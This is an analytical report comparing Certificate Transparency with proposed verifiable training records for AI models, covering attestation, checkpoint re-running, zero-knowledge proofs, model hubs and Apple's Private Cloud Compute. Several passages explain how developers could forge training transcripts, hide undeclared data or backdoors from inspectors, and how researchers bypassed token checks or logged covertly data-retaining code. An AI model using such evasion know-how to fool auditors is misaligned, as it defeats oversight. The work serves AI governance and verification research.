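There seems to be no recent published estimate of the share of certificates in use that are missing from the logs. The most direct estimate comes from VanderSloot, Amann and colleagues (2016), who compared several ways of finding certificates, including the logs, monitored network traffic and scans of the internet. The logs and the scans collected by the search engine Censys together contained over 99 per cent of the certificates found by any method. That figure doesn't show how many were in the logs alone, and the study predates Chrome's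 general rule.

The 2018 measurements count receipts rather than log entries, and a certificate can be logged without a receipt reaching the browser. The results also depend heavily on whether certificates or connections are counted. Scheitle and colleagues scanned the internet on 18 May 2018, less than three weeks after the cut-off date, and found embedded receipts in 68.7 per cent of 42.8 million certificates. They also monitored traffic leaving the University of California at Berkeley for about a year, up to the same month, and found receipts in only 32.6 per cent of 26.5 billion connections. A few popular services account for much of the traffic, so logging many more certificates can have little effect on the share of connections with receipts.

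In a more recent study, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a year of campus network traffic and found logged certificates even from some issuers outside the public databases of CAs, provided their signatures led back to a trusted root. This suggests that logging has spread beyond the best-known issuers, but it does not measure coverage.

Any such study can count only the certificates that researchers observe. Scans find the certificates that servers present to anyone who connects, and traffic monitoring captures those that pass through one network. An attacker who shows a false certificate to a single victim for an hour would probably escape both. A finding that 99 per cent of certificates were logged would therefore apply only to observed certificates, and there would be no reliable way to estimate the rest.

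For certificates that browsers accept, the rule itself is better evidence of logging. Every certificate from before Chrome's cut-off has expired, and an up-to-date browser rejects any public certificate that lacks receipts from two log operators. A site that works normally in Chrome must therefore have these receipts, unless a company administrator has set an exception. Auditing is still needed to check whether the log operators kept their promises to add the certificates.

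The rule did not cover certificates that were never presented to a browser. A company might want one from a public CA for equipment that does not check receipts, and until 2026 a customer could ask the CA not to log it. DigiCert (2026) says in *DigiCert to Enforce CT Logging for All Public TLS Certificates* that some customers did so to keep domain names private. Most customers did not, but the company gives no numbers, and outsiders could not have counted the unlogged certificates.

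### The rule of 15 June 2026

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), which sets the conditions under which Chrome trusts a CA, has since made logging precertificates mandatory. Since 15 June 2026, a CA must submit every precertificate for a website certificate to at least one log that Chrome recognises before it issues the certificate. The policy previously only recommended logging precertificates within 24 hours, and it still only recommends this for final certificates.

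Google's separate policy on receipts is compatible with the root policy, though it seems to contradict it. The root policy requires an entry in one log, while the receipts policy covers the evidence that has to reach the browser, which must come from at least two logs. The receipts policy states that a CA may issue a certificate without enough receipts, that this does not violate the root program, and that the certificate will "simply fail to validate" in Chrome.

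If a CA logs a precertificate in one log and then issues the certificate without embedding any receipts, it has complied with the root policy. Chrome will refuse the certificate, but that may not matter if the customer wants it for a payment terminal. If the CA doesn't log the precertificate anywhere, Chrome will still refuse the certificate, but the CA will also have broken the root policy. It must then publish an incident report, and Google can restrict its certificates or remove it from the list of trusted CAs.

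The wording may leave a gap, because it covers only the precertificates that a CA issues. If a CA issued a final certificate without a precertificate, only the recommendation on final certificates would apply. Google is unlikely to welcome that reading, and CAs have taken a stricter one. DigiCert told its customers that the policy requires CAs to log both precertificates and final certificates, which goes further than the text. DigiCert removed its opt-out on 1 June.

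Logging final certificates as well as precertificates helps outsiders find CA errors. Scheitle and colleagues compared the two and found 16 certificates from four CAs with invalid receipts. In most of them, the CA's software had only put some fields in a different order, but one certificate from the Hungarian CA NetLock listed entirely different website names from its precertificate. Browsers would reject such a certificate because the receipts don't match its contents, but without the final version nobody else could see what the CA had done wrong. Logging final certificates also adds load, and some logs ran into performance problems when Let's Encrypt started doing it in 2018.

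The new duty covers nearly every certificate that public CAs issue, not just those that browsers accept, but it relies on a different kind of enforcement. A browser can refuse an unlogged certificate without knowing about any others, whereas Google can punish a CA for an unlogged certificate only after learning that it exists. IdenTrust (2026) reported in February that it had found several of its own test certificates missing from the logs after they failed to validate in a browser. It revoked them and filed a public incident report, although logging was still only recommended. A CA that wanted to hide a certificate would keep it away from browsers and would not report itself. A duty on AI developers to log every training run would have the same weakness.

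The logging requirement also gives some organizations a reason to stop using public certificates. DigiCert advises customers who need to keep their server names secret to use a private CA, which Chrome's policy does not cover. The logs may therefore become more complete partly because there are fewer public certificates to log.

### Old browsers and unread entries

Chrome stops requiring receipts when its log list is more than 70 days old. If a laptop's newest list dates from 1 March and the laptop then goes unused all spring, Chrome won't require receipts after 10 May until it gets an update. Google delivers the list both with new versions of Chrome and separately, so an attacker would have to block both to cause this.

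An incident in mid-2017 shows why the limit exists. A company with many websites began sending receipts from a new log. The latest version of Chrome recognised the log, but many users had slightly older copies, which treated the receipts as invalid. The sites kept working only because Chrome did not yet require receipts from them. With the time limit, Google knows that a fixed period after it admits a new log, every copy of Chrome that still enforces the rule will recognise that log. Google strongly encourages other browsers to set a similar limit. The drawback is that Chrome stops enforcing the rule on devices where it isn't updated, and these are often the least secure in other ways too.

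Even when browsers enforce the rule, a log entry does not help if nobody acts on it. Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the internet addresses of websites. An attacker on the network with a false certificate for this service could read or alter a user's encrypted lookups. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) disclosed that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Microsoft's root program included Fina, so Windows trusted its certificates.

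*Mis-issued TLS Certificates for 1.1.1.1 DNS Service* (Cyber Security News, 2025) reports that three of the twelve certificates came to public attention on 3 September 2025 through a post in an online security forum, four months after Fina had issued them. By then, the earliest of the twelve had gone unnoticed for about a year and a half. Fina said it had issued the certificates while testing its systems. Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack but, as quoted by Red Hot Cyber, said it had to assume the private key was outside its control.

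Cloudflare was in a better position than most to notice, since it operates logs. But its alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes a statement in which Cloudflare told customers that it had too many names and certificates to review by hand. Cloudflare had not switched on alerts for all its domains because its monitoring produced so many irrelevant results.

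Other people read the logs much faster. Scheitle and colleagues logged certificates for websites they had set up as bait, and within minutes strangers began scanning the sites, probably for weaknesses. Smaller site owners often rely on a monitoring service to read the logs for them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) warn in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that a fraudulent certificate can escape detection if the service returns an incomplete list of certificates for the owner's domain.

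Cloudflare could tell the entries were false once it looked at them, because it knew which certificates it had ordered. An outsider reading a log of training runs would have no list of actual runs to compare it with, so the entries would have to include evidence that they were true.

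## What an attested training record would say and how it could be checked

An attested training record would identify a file of weights, describe the run that produced it and include evidence for that description. In the invented entry below, a company called Example Labs uses 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on 15 trillion tokens.

| Field | Sample entry | Use to a reader |
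|---|---|---|
| Weights | hash of the released file | shows whether a given file is the one described |
| Developer | Example Labs, with its public key | shows who is answerable for the entry |
| Dates | 2 March to 16 April 2026 | with the hardware, sets an upper limit on compute |
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | allows comparison with legal thresholds |
| Hardware | 4,096 H100 chips in one data centre | with the dates, sets an upper limit on compute |
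| Code | hash of the training program and its settings | commits the developer to one version without revealing it |
| Data | root of a Merkle tree over the training files | commits the developer to one dataset without revealing it |
| Ancestor runs | none | leads to earlier entries, if there are any |
| Evidence | signature, attestation or proof | supports the other fields |

The weights field identifies one exact file by its hash. If a user rounds the weights to fit the model on a smaller computer, the new file has a different hash and matches no entry. Whether that file needs its own record depends on how the rules count ancestor runs.

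A reader can test some fields against each other. Shavit takes an H100 to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 45 days, 4,096 of them could do at most

4,096 × 45 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The declared compute is about 40 per cent of that, which is believable because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The entry would be impossible with 500 chips. But anyone inventing a run can do the same multiplication and choose consistent numbers.

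The record's value therefore depends mostly on the evidence field, which could hold anything from the developer's signature alone to a mathematical proof of the whole run. A signature takes almost no effort to produce but requires readers to trust the developer completely. A proof would require very little trust, but nobody can yet produce one for a large model.

### The developer's signature

Example Labs fills in the fields and signs them with its private key. The signature proves that whoever holds the key made these statements about this file, but it proves nothing about the run. Meiklejohn and colleagues' proposal to sign models and log the signing offers this level of assurance.

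A logged signature still makes a false training record a little harder for a developer to hide. The developer can't withdraw the entry, quietly edit it as it could a model card, or show a customer one version and a regulator another. If a court or a former employee later produces the real training files, anyone can see the contradiction.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation shifts some trust from the developer to the hardware maker. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a tool that the start-up Mithril Security built with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that most servers already have. As the machine starts up, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and important system files. AICert then adds hashes of the training code and data and, at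 the end, of the weights. The TPM signs the result with a key that Millet describes in *AICert v1.0* as tamper-resistant. A reader who has the training data can hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash.

A matching hash shows which data went into the fine-tuning, but somebody still has to examine the data. Aguirre and Millet therefore claim too much when they write that a verifier could use such a record to confirm that the fine-tuning added no backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off. They acknowledge that the project does not yet deal with poisoned datasets.

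AICert is a proof of concept for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, on rented machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its developers say it has had no outside audit and its robustness is untested. Neither description of AICert gives a figure for how much it slows training. It uses virtual TPMs, which Microsoft supplies in software, so a reader has to trust Microsoft too.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel's research laboratory, resembles Certificate Transparency more closely because it combines attestation with a public log. A program running beside the training job hashes every dataset, model and setting that goes into or comes out of the job. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the machine that shuts out other software and signs a statement of what ran inside. The program puts the hashes and this statement into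 a signed record. Each record also includes hashes of the records for its inputs, so a reader can trace a model back through earlier stages. The records go into a Merkle tree that only allows additions, adapted from an existing log for software signatures.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried this on two small cases, fine-tuning the early language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training overhead stayed under 8 per cent in what they call preliminary tests. However, their environment protects work on Intel CPUs, while large runs use GPUs and similar chips, for which they say attestation remains difficult. Their figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead Example Labs would face.

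Atlas also requires readers to trust more people than Certificate Transparency does. It assumes that the log's operator is honest, whereas certificate logs use receipts, consistency proofs and auditing to guard against a dishonest one. Atlas doesn't cover physical attacks either. As Shavit notes, security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, and a developer that owns its data centre has that access. He proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, since most such attacks leave visible damage.

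### Re-running part of the training

An inspector can also check a run by repeating some of it. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at intervals during training. In Shavit's design, the developer keeps a transcript with these checkpoints, the settings, and the data in the order it was used. The inspector picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the first of each pair, trains on the listed data, and checks whether the result is close to the second. An exact match is unlikely, because chips can add and round numbers in slightly different ways each time.

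Shavit proposes linking the transcript to real chips by having their firmware copy the weights in memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy. The developer would later have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Each chip holds only a slice of a large model, but that slice contains at least millions of values, so it should be very hard to find a second believable run that produces it. This is a proposed design whose overhead has not been measured, and Shavit left its central piece, a reliable test for forged transcripts, to later work.

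*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses that problem. A developer that can choose its starting weights could easily forge a record by training on forbidden data and then presenting the finished weights as the random ones it began with. The paper's protocol therefore requires the developer to derive the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a short number of its own choice. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document changes both, so the developer can't work backwards from the finished model to a permitted dataset.

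Their cheaper test uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just trained on. For a passage d and a checkpoint W they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss is the model's prediction error. If average loss on unseen text is 3.10 and loss on the passage is 3.04, M is 0.06. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage and then fade. If it doesn't, the developer may have made the checkpoint up. A sample of 1 per cent of the data is enough, and Choi and colleagues calculate that their new tests would cost 1.3 per cent of the original training. Re-running segments would cost extra.

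They tested the method on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters and on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. By the formula given earlier, the GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute in the sample record. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs and transcripts with invented checkpoints, and could also distinguish complete training segments from ones that skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data.

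Undeclared extra data is harder to catch, because the inspector can't test for text that the developer never mentioned. Re-running reveals it only if the inspector picks the right segment. If the developer had added data to one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments and the inspector re-ran three at random, the chance of picking that segment would be about 17 per cent. A large addition also makes the weights move unusually far, which shows the inspector where to look, but a modest one in a few segments would get through. This method is therefore worst at finding a small set of dangerous documents or a backdoor that takes little data to insert.

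The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model produces much of its training data during the run, so nobody can hash that data in advance. The survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this limit and the related unsolved problem of showing that a model did not train on a particular dataset.

Repeating the entire run would leave fewer gaps but would roughly double the computation. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor repeats the training while controlling for differences between machines. In one of the paper's comparisons, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5 seconds.

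Re-running any of the training requires suitable hardware and an inspector whom the developer trusts with its data, code and weights. Shavit suggests using a neutral group of machines, cut off from outside networks, that both sides have checked. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript. It would later load the real files onto these machines, where the inspector could run tests without seeing the raw data.

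### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. For a training record, it would show that the code and data used in the run produced the recorded weights, with readers seeing only hashes of all three. Readers would have to trust the mathematics and a public checking program, but no inspector would need to see the data. Checking such a proof is quick, but producing it takes far more work than the original computation.

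Researchers have so far proved small pieces of training. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) covered logistic regression, a statistical model much simpler than a neural network. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) covered neural networks with a system called Kaizen. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and VeriLoRA prove steps of adapter fine-tuning, in which the developer leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. VeriLoRA is the largest example in a comparison by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in their June 2026 proposal, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

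*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proof of training", but the name is misleading because the proof covers only the finished model. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed first, the developer can't tailor them to the test. This could support a field for test results, but the developer could produce the same proof even if the model's recorded training history were completely false.

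| Work | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | training a logistic regression | under 10 minutes, plus nearly an hour of preparation |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | one training step of a simplified image network with 10 million parameters | about 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | one step of adapter fine-tuning | 16.8 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | one step of adapter fine-tuning on a model with 13 billion parameters | about 250 seconds |
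| Liang and colleagues | a test score of a finished model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, adding up benchmarks of separate operations |

The Kaizen time is the one Liang and colleagues report. At that rate, proving 18,000 steps in sequence, as many as in the GPT-2 run, would take 188 days, even though the model is less than a tenth the size of the one in that run. Proving adapter fine-tuning is closer to practical use. At 16.8 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove, and a laptop can check the final proof in 0.18 seconds, but that proof would not cover the run that produced the underlying model.

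Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs could cover the largest runs if auditors sampled the computation instead of asking for a proof of all of it. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In their own scheme, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step, and a device that the auditor installs on the network hashes the traffic between machines. Without this device, the developer would make all the hashes and could publish a consistent set for a run that never happened.

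The auditor then picks a step and some random positions within one of its results. The developer repeats the step and proves that the values at those positions follow from the committed data, weights and code. With 4,605 positions, an alteration that affects 1 per cent of the values would escape with probability

0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰.

This applies only to results the auditor checks, so the number of checks also matters. If the developer trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs would find at least one undeclared item with probability 1 − α^(−Q). A 99 per cent chance of detection takes seven checks if the developer used twice the declared data, and 49 if it used a tenth more.

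Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured only part of their scheme's overhead. The scheme requires exactly repeatable runs, so the chips must add numbers in a fixed order. This slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 per cent with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with sequences of 8,192. The total overhead of 2 to 10 per cent for a 405-billion-parameter model is an estimate, as are the seven hours that 1,024 GPUs would take to prove one full step.

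They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, if work on 13 open problems goes well. One is to prove backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for a language model of even a million parameters in the arithmetic that GPUs actually use. Nobody has done this, and they say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The 36-month estimate deserves little weight until someone succeeds. The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning and "mixture of experts" models such as DeepSeek-V3, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

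The operator of a log that opened now could ask Example Labs for a signature and a promise to keep its transcript for inspection. Evidence that requires less trust exists only for much smaller jobs.

### Why logging an entry does not make it true

A certificate log will accept a false certificate if a recognised CA signed it, as happened with Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1. A training log could accept a false record in the same way. Its Merkle tree would show only that nobody had altered Example Labs' entry since it appeared. If the company had used twice the compute it declared, the tree would not reveal the error.

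A domain owner can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, but training records have no equivalent of the domain owner. The developer knows most about the run, but it wrote the entry and may have a motive to lie, such as staying below a legal threshold or hiding the use of copyrighted books. The people a lie might harm have nothing to compare the entry with, so a year without disputes is only weak evidence that a record is true.

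Some outsiders have partial knowledge. A developer can spot an entry that someone else has made in its name, or its own released file under another company's name, although a search by hash would miss the file if even one weight had been changed. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, but it has a customer to protect, and some developers use their own data centres instead. Employees know more than either, but they take a considerable risk if they speak up.

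Researchers could also examine the released model. If it can reproduce books that are missing from a published list of its training data, the list is probably incomplete. Researchers could also search the whole log for contradictions, such as two entries that claim the same chips in the same week, if the hardware field included serial numbers. These checks would catch careless lies more easily than careful ones. They would also need funding, because domain owners have a reason to pay for certificate monitoring, but no comparable group would pay for these checks.

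Spoczynski and colleagues suggest that model users, vendors or regulators could verify records by comparing them with expectations set in advance. Most users have no expectations beyond what the developer has told them. A regulator is the strongest candidate because it can demand the files behind the hashes, question staff and have part of the run repeated. But checking the public log would then depend on an inspection service, whereas a domain owner can recognise a false certificate without anyone's permission.

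### What a record could keep secret

Developers would object to publishing their code and data, much as some companies objected to exposing their server names in certificate logs. Some CAs and customers wanted to redact those names, so that the log would show payroll.bank.example as ?.bank.example and only the certificate would contain the full name. The IETF group working on a second version of the standard drafted rules for redaction.

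Redaction hides the server's name, which is what a monitor most needs to know. A bank that sees an entry for ?.bank.example learns that someone has a certificate for one of its servers, but not which one. If the bank has thousands of servers and several departments that order certificates, it may be unable to tell whether it ordered this one, and an attacker could request redaction too.

Browser policy largely settled the dispute in favour of full names. When Symantec let customers strip names from logged copies, Chrome rejected the receipts. The IETF left redaction out of the second version, published in 2021. Site owners who wanted secrecy could use a private CA or order a wildcard certificate, which covers every name directly under bank.example without listing any. But a company can't keep a server's name secret if it wants the public's browsers to accept a certificate containing that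 name.

Putting a hash of the name in the log would not have helped much. Anyone could have hashed likely names, such as payroll.bank.example and mail.bank.example, and looked for matches. Nobody can guess an entire training dataset this way, so its hash is safe to publish. A short field is a different matter, because a computer can try every plausible number of chips in moments. The usual remedy is to publish

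c = H(value, r),

where r is a long random number that the developer keeps. Outsiders can no longer test guesses, and the developer can later reveal the value and r to show what it committed to.

The redaction dispute suggests that any field a gatekeeper or monitor needs in order to act should stay readable, such as the hash of the weights, the developer's name, the compute and any ancestor runs. The developer could commit to the code, data and model design by publishing only their hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a similar division. In their scheme, the developer publishes any limits it has promised to respect, such as a cap on compute, but only a hash of the detailed training specification, from which outsiders could infer little more than the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

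Committing to the data as a Merkle tree also allows partial disclosure. In a copyright case, Example Labs could show a court that a licensed file was in its dataset by revealing the file and a short inclusion proof. Showing that a book was absent is harder. If the developer sorts the tree by hash, it can prove that an exact file is missing, but a copy with an extra space has a different hash and could still be in the tree.

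A commitment is also useless if the developer deletes the files behind it. Shavit notes that each saved checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes, so a rule would have to specify how long developers must keep the files and who pays to store them. It would also have to give someone the right to see them. Otherwise, the hashed fields would stop Example Labs from changing its account of the run, but nobody could make the company disclose that account.

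## Who could refuse unlogged weights

A website's owner cannot choose which browsers visitors use, so the site's certificate has to meet the requirements of all the main browsers. AI has no comparable checkpoint. Model hubs, cloud companies, users' devices, model-loading software and chips could each refuse unlogged weights, but each would handle only some models and could examine only part of what it handled.

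| Gatekeeper | What it can examine | What refusal costs the developer | Models that never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | the weights file | downloads, until the developer posts the file elsewhere | models with hosted access only, and internal ones |
| Cloud host | weights it serves itself, but usually not those its customers load | sales through that host | models run in the developer's own data centres |
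| User's device | an attestation from the server | requests from those devices | models with no outside users |
| Loading software | the weights file as it opens | users who leave the check switched on | models run with other software |
| Chip | the data it processes | use of that chip | models run on other or older chips |

A regulator could also refuse models, though only if a law made developers submit something for it to check.

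### Model hubs

A hub is the easiest place for the check, because it holds the whole file. Hugging Face already displays a SHA-256 hash, the kind of fingerprint that certificate logs use, for each large file. To apply an acceptance rule, it would look up the hash in the training log, verify an inclusion proof, and compare the developer named in the entry with the account that uploaded the file. Large models are usually split into several files, so the entry would need a single hash of the list of file hashes.

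Hubs currently ask for much less. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and offers commit signing, in which a publisher signs each change to a model with a key it keeps. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two studies that found fewer than 2 per cent of the hub's models used commit signing. Researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which attackers could exploit, and one maintainer can have access to hundreds of models. Other researchers found over a hundred cases of malware on the hub, as well as impostors using names similar to those of well-known publishers.

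Managing a signing key takes work, and users can download an unsigned model as easily as a signed one. A project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, removes that work by using Sigstore, an existing system for signing software. The publisher logs in with an account it already has. Its software generates a temporary key, and Sigstore's CA issues a certificate that ties the key to the account. The software then signs the model and records the signing in a public log called Rekor. Google (2025) notes in a post on the project that publishers no longer have to manage keys or replace them after a theft. By 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues had released the signing tool as an open-source library and were working to add it to model hubs.

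If Hugging Face made these signatures compulsory and checked who had signed, a thief with a leaked token could no longer swap Example Labs' model for another, because the thief could not sign as Example Labs. An impostor could still open an account under a similar name and add its own valid signature.

Neither check would reveal how the model was trained. Google's post says users can trust a signed model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised, which is much of what a training record would have to establish.

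A hub's refusal would do little harm to a famous developer, since its users would follow a link to another hub, perhaps abroad, or to the developer's own website. An unknown developer relies more on the hub to be found. The rule would also disrupt the hub's ordinary business. People come to Hugging Face to adapt models, and every adapted or compressed copy is a new file with a new hash. The hub would have to demand records from thousands of hobbyists or exempt adapted models, and if it exempted them, anyone trying to avoid the rule could claim their model was adapted.

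Hugging Face may not make this decision alone. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. A strict acceptance rule would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Nvidia also publishes its own models and sells chips to the developers whose models the hub would refuse. Google has a similar conflict of interest on the web, where it makes the leading browser, operates logs and issues certificates.

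### Cloud hosts

In one kind of cloud service, the host keeps a catalogue of models and charges customers for each request. The host has the weights, so it could check them as a hub would and refuse to list a model without a record. The developer would lose sales through that host but could still sell through others or run its own service.

Some hosts rent out machines and let the customer load whatever it likes. Contracts usually forbid the host from inspecting what the customer runs, and newer hardware can prevent it. Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that a trusted execution environment disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, so nobody outside can watch or alter the program while it runs. AI developers want this protection because it makes their weights harder to steal, but it also prevents a host from checking whether a customer's weights are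 in a log.

A host could find out whether a customer's weights are in the log, without seeing them, by renting large groups of chips only to customers who use an approved loading program. The program would check the weights against the log inside the protected environment and send the host a signed result. Atlas, the system that Spoczynski and colleagues designed, already asks cloud providers to install its attestation program, but that program does not turn away customers who lack records.

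Customers would also have to trust the host. Atlas treats hubs and cloud providers as possible attackers, because a hub could attach one model's signature to another and a provider could secretly serve a smaller model than customers paid for. Customers need evidence from the server itself to rule this out.

### How Apple's devices refuse a server

A user of a hosted model receives only its outputs, and many different sets of weights could produce the same sentence. If the server's hardware attests to what it is running, the user's device can refuse to send data without an acceptable attestation.

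Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, works this way. It handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the model on the device. Apple built it to protect users' data, so the rule is meant to keep that data away from unapproved software. The main steps, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes them, are these:

1. Apple prepares a software release for its servers and enters the release's measurements, which are hashes of the code, in an append-only public log. It promises to publish the program files within 90 days, or sooner if the related software updates come out first.
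2. A server starts up. Its hardware runs only code that Apple has signed, and a security component called the Secure Enclave protects the server's private keys from copying.
3. A user asks a phone to summarise a long email. The phone contacts PCC through another company's relay, which hides its internet address, and presents a token that does not identify the user. A load balancer that doesn't know who is asking offers the phone a small group of servers.
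4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for a release in the public log that matches the attested measurements.
5. The phone encrypts the email and makes the decryption key available only to servers that passed the check.
6. One of these servers decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

A server running unlogged software receives nothing it can read. As in Chrome, the user's device makes the check, so the server's operator cannot skip it. The log also makes up for a weakness of attestation, which confirms that the intended software is running but not that it is free of flaws or backdoors. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that users who don't build the whole software stack themselves therefore need more than attestation. Researchers can download each PCC release,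 check the log's consistency, and run the software in a simulated server on a Mac.

PCC is a company's rule for its own servers, and it has far less separation of powers than Certificate Transparency. Apple makes the phone, writes the server software, approves it and publishes the log, whereas Chrome requires receipts from two log operators that are independent of each other. If Apple decided to log a harmful release, its phones would accept it, and the only remaining protection would be that outsiders might notice.

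In June 2026 Apple extended the rule to machines it does not own. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud servers with Nvidia and Intel chips, but that Apple devices would still trust only software Apple had approved. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that PCC uses. For components that could leak user data if an attacker took them over, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. The full protections were to arrive gradually during a summer preview. This is a useful precedent for an acceptance rule on weights because it shows that a device maker can set conditions for another company's data centre.

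### Whether Apple's log covers weights

Apple has promised to publish measurements of "all code running on PCC" in a log and to release the operating system, applications and other executable files. Model weights are data that this code loads. Apple says that code and "model assets" have the same protection against tampering, but it promises log entries only for the code.

Apple's detailed documentation leaves some doubt about whether outsiders can check the weights in service. A contents list from Apple's security guide, copied by the tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions "cloud-distributed assets" that help control a server after it starts. These assets could include weights, but the list does not show whether Apple logs them. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers outsiders "demonstration models" to run in the simulated server, but this does not show that they can examine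 the models in service.

Outsiders have had to infer from PCC's answers which model it was running. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found a way to send PCC their own questions. They tested the model between December 2025 and early March 2026. Apple announced a new model in January, so they repeated some questions and concluded from the answers that the old one was still in use.

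The researchers also gave the model MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. They included five worked examples in each prompt, as Apple did in 2024, but the model scored noticeably below Apple's published results. One of their four possible explanations was that Apple served a slightly different model from the one it had tested. They thought differences in setup were more important, but could not be sure. If each server had attested to a public hash of its weights, they could have seen whether the model had changed. If Apple had also published the hash of the model it tested, they could have checked whether it was serving that same model.

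Even for software, a log entry may not let outsiders confirm what a program does. According to Dittmar and colleagues, researchers cannot check PCC's program files by rebuilding them from source, because Apple does not publish all the code or support reproducible builds. The published server code includes a check on the signature of a user's long-term access token. When Dittmar and colleagues replaced that signature with zeros, the servers still processed their requests, so the check seemed to be switched off. Tokens meant for one use also worked between two and five times. These faults concern access to PCC and do not let an unlogged server read a request, but they show that a running system may not behave as its published code suggests.

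Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, examined the same problem with a small model of PCC on their own computers. In their setup, a client accepts a program B if

valid attestation for B, and hash of B ∈ log.

Researchers wrote two programs that processed photographs and entered both in the log. One only processed the photographs, while the other also kept about 48 kilobytes of training information from each. Both passed the client's checks and returned identical images for all 27 test photographs. The second program could use the information it had kept to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

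The result follows from the design, since the researchers approved both programs, and it doesn't show that Apple does anything similar. The two programs had different hashes, so an inspector who compared their code could have found the addition. Weights would be harder to inspect. If a log contained the hashes of two models and one had a hidden backdoor, nobody could find the backdoor by reading billions of numbers as they would read a program.

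### Services from Google, Meta and Tinfoil

Google and Meta launched similar services in 2025. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own TPU chips. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor's approval of the design and promised further attestation later. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the system, including the cryptography of its public log, which covers program files. Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp messages, has the user's phone check the server's software against hashes in a log kept by another company. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds, and Meta had left out a protection that the relevant internet standard requires.

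According to documentation from the start-up Tinfoil (2026), an attestation covers the code and settings present when a server starts, but the server usually loads the weights from disk afterwards. Tinfoil therefore publishes a commitment to the weights and lets customers' software verify it on every request.

The method, called Modelwrap, starts from a fixed version of a model on Hugging Face. Tinfoil packs the files into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over its blocks. The root goes into the server's settings, which the attestation covers. When the server reads a block, a Linux feature called dm-verity checks it against the root, so altered weights fail to load. The 140-gigabyte model from the earlier examples would fill about 34 million blocks of 4 kilobytes each. With a 32-byte hash for each block, the lowest level of the tree would be about 1.1 gigabytes, less than 1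 per cent of the model's size.

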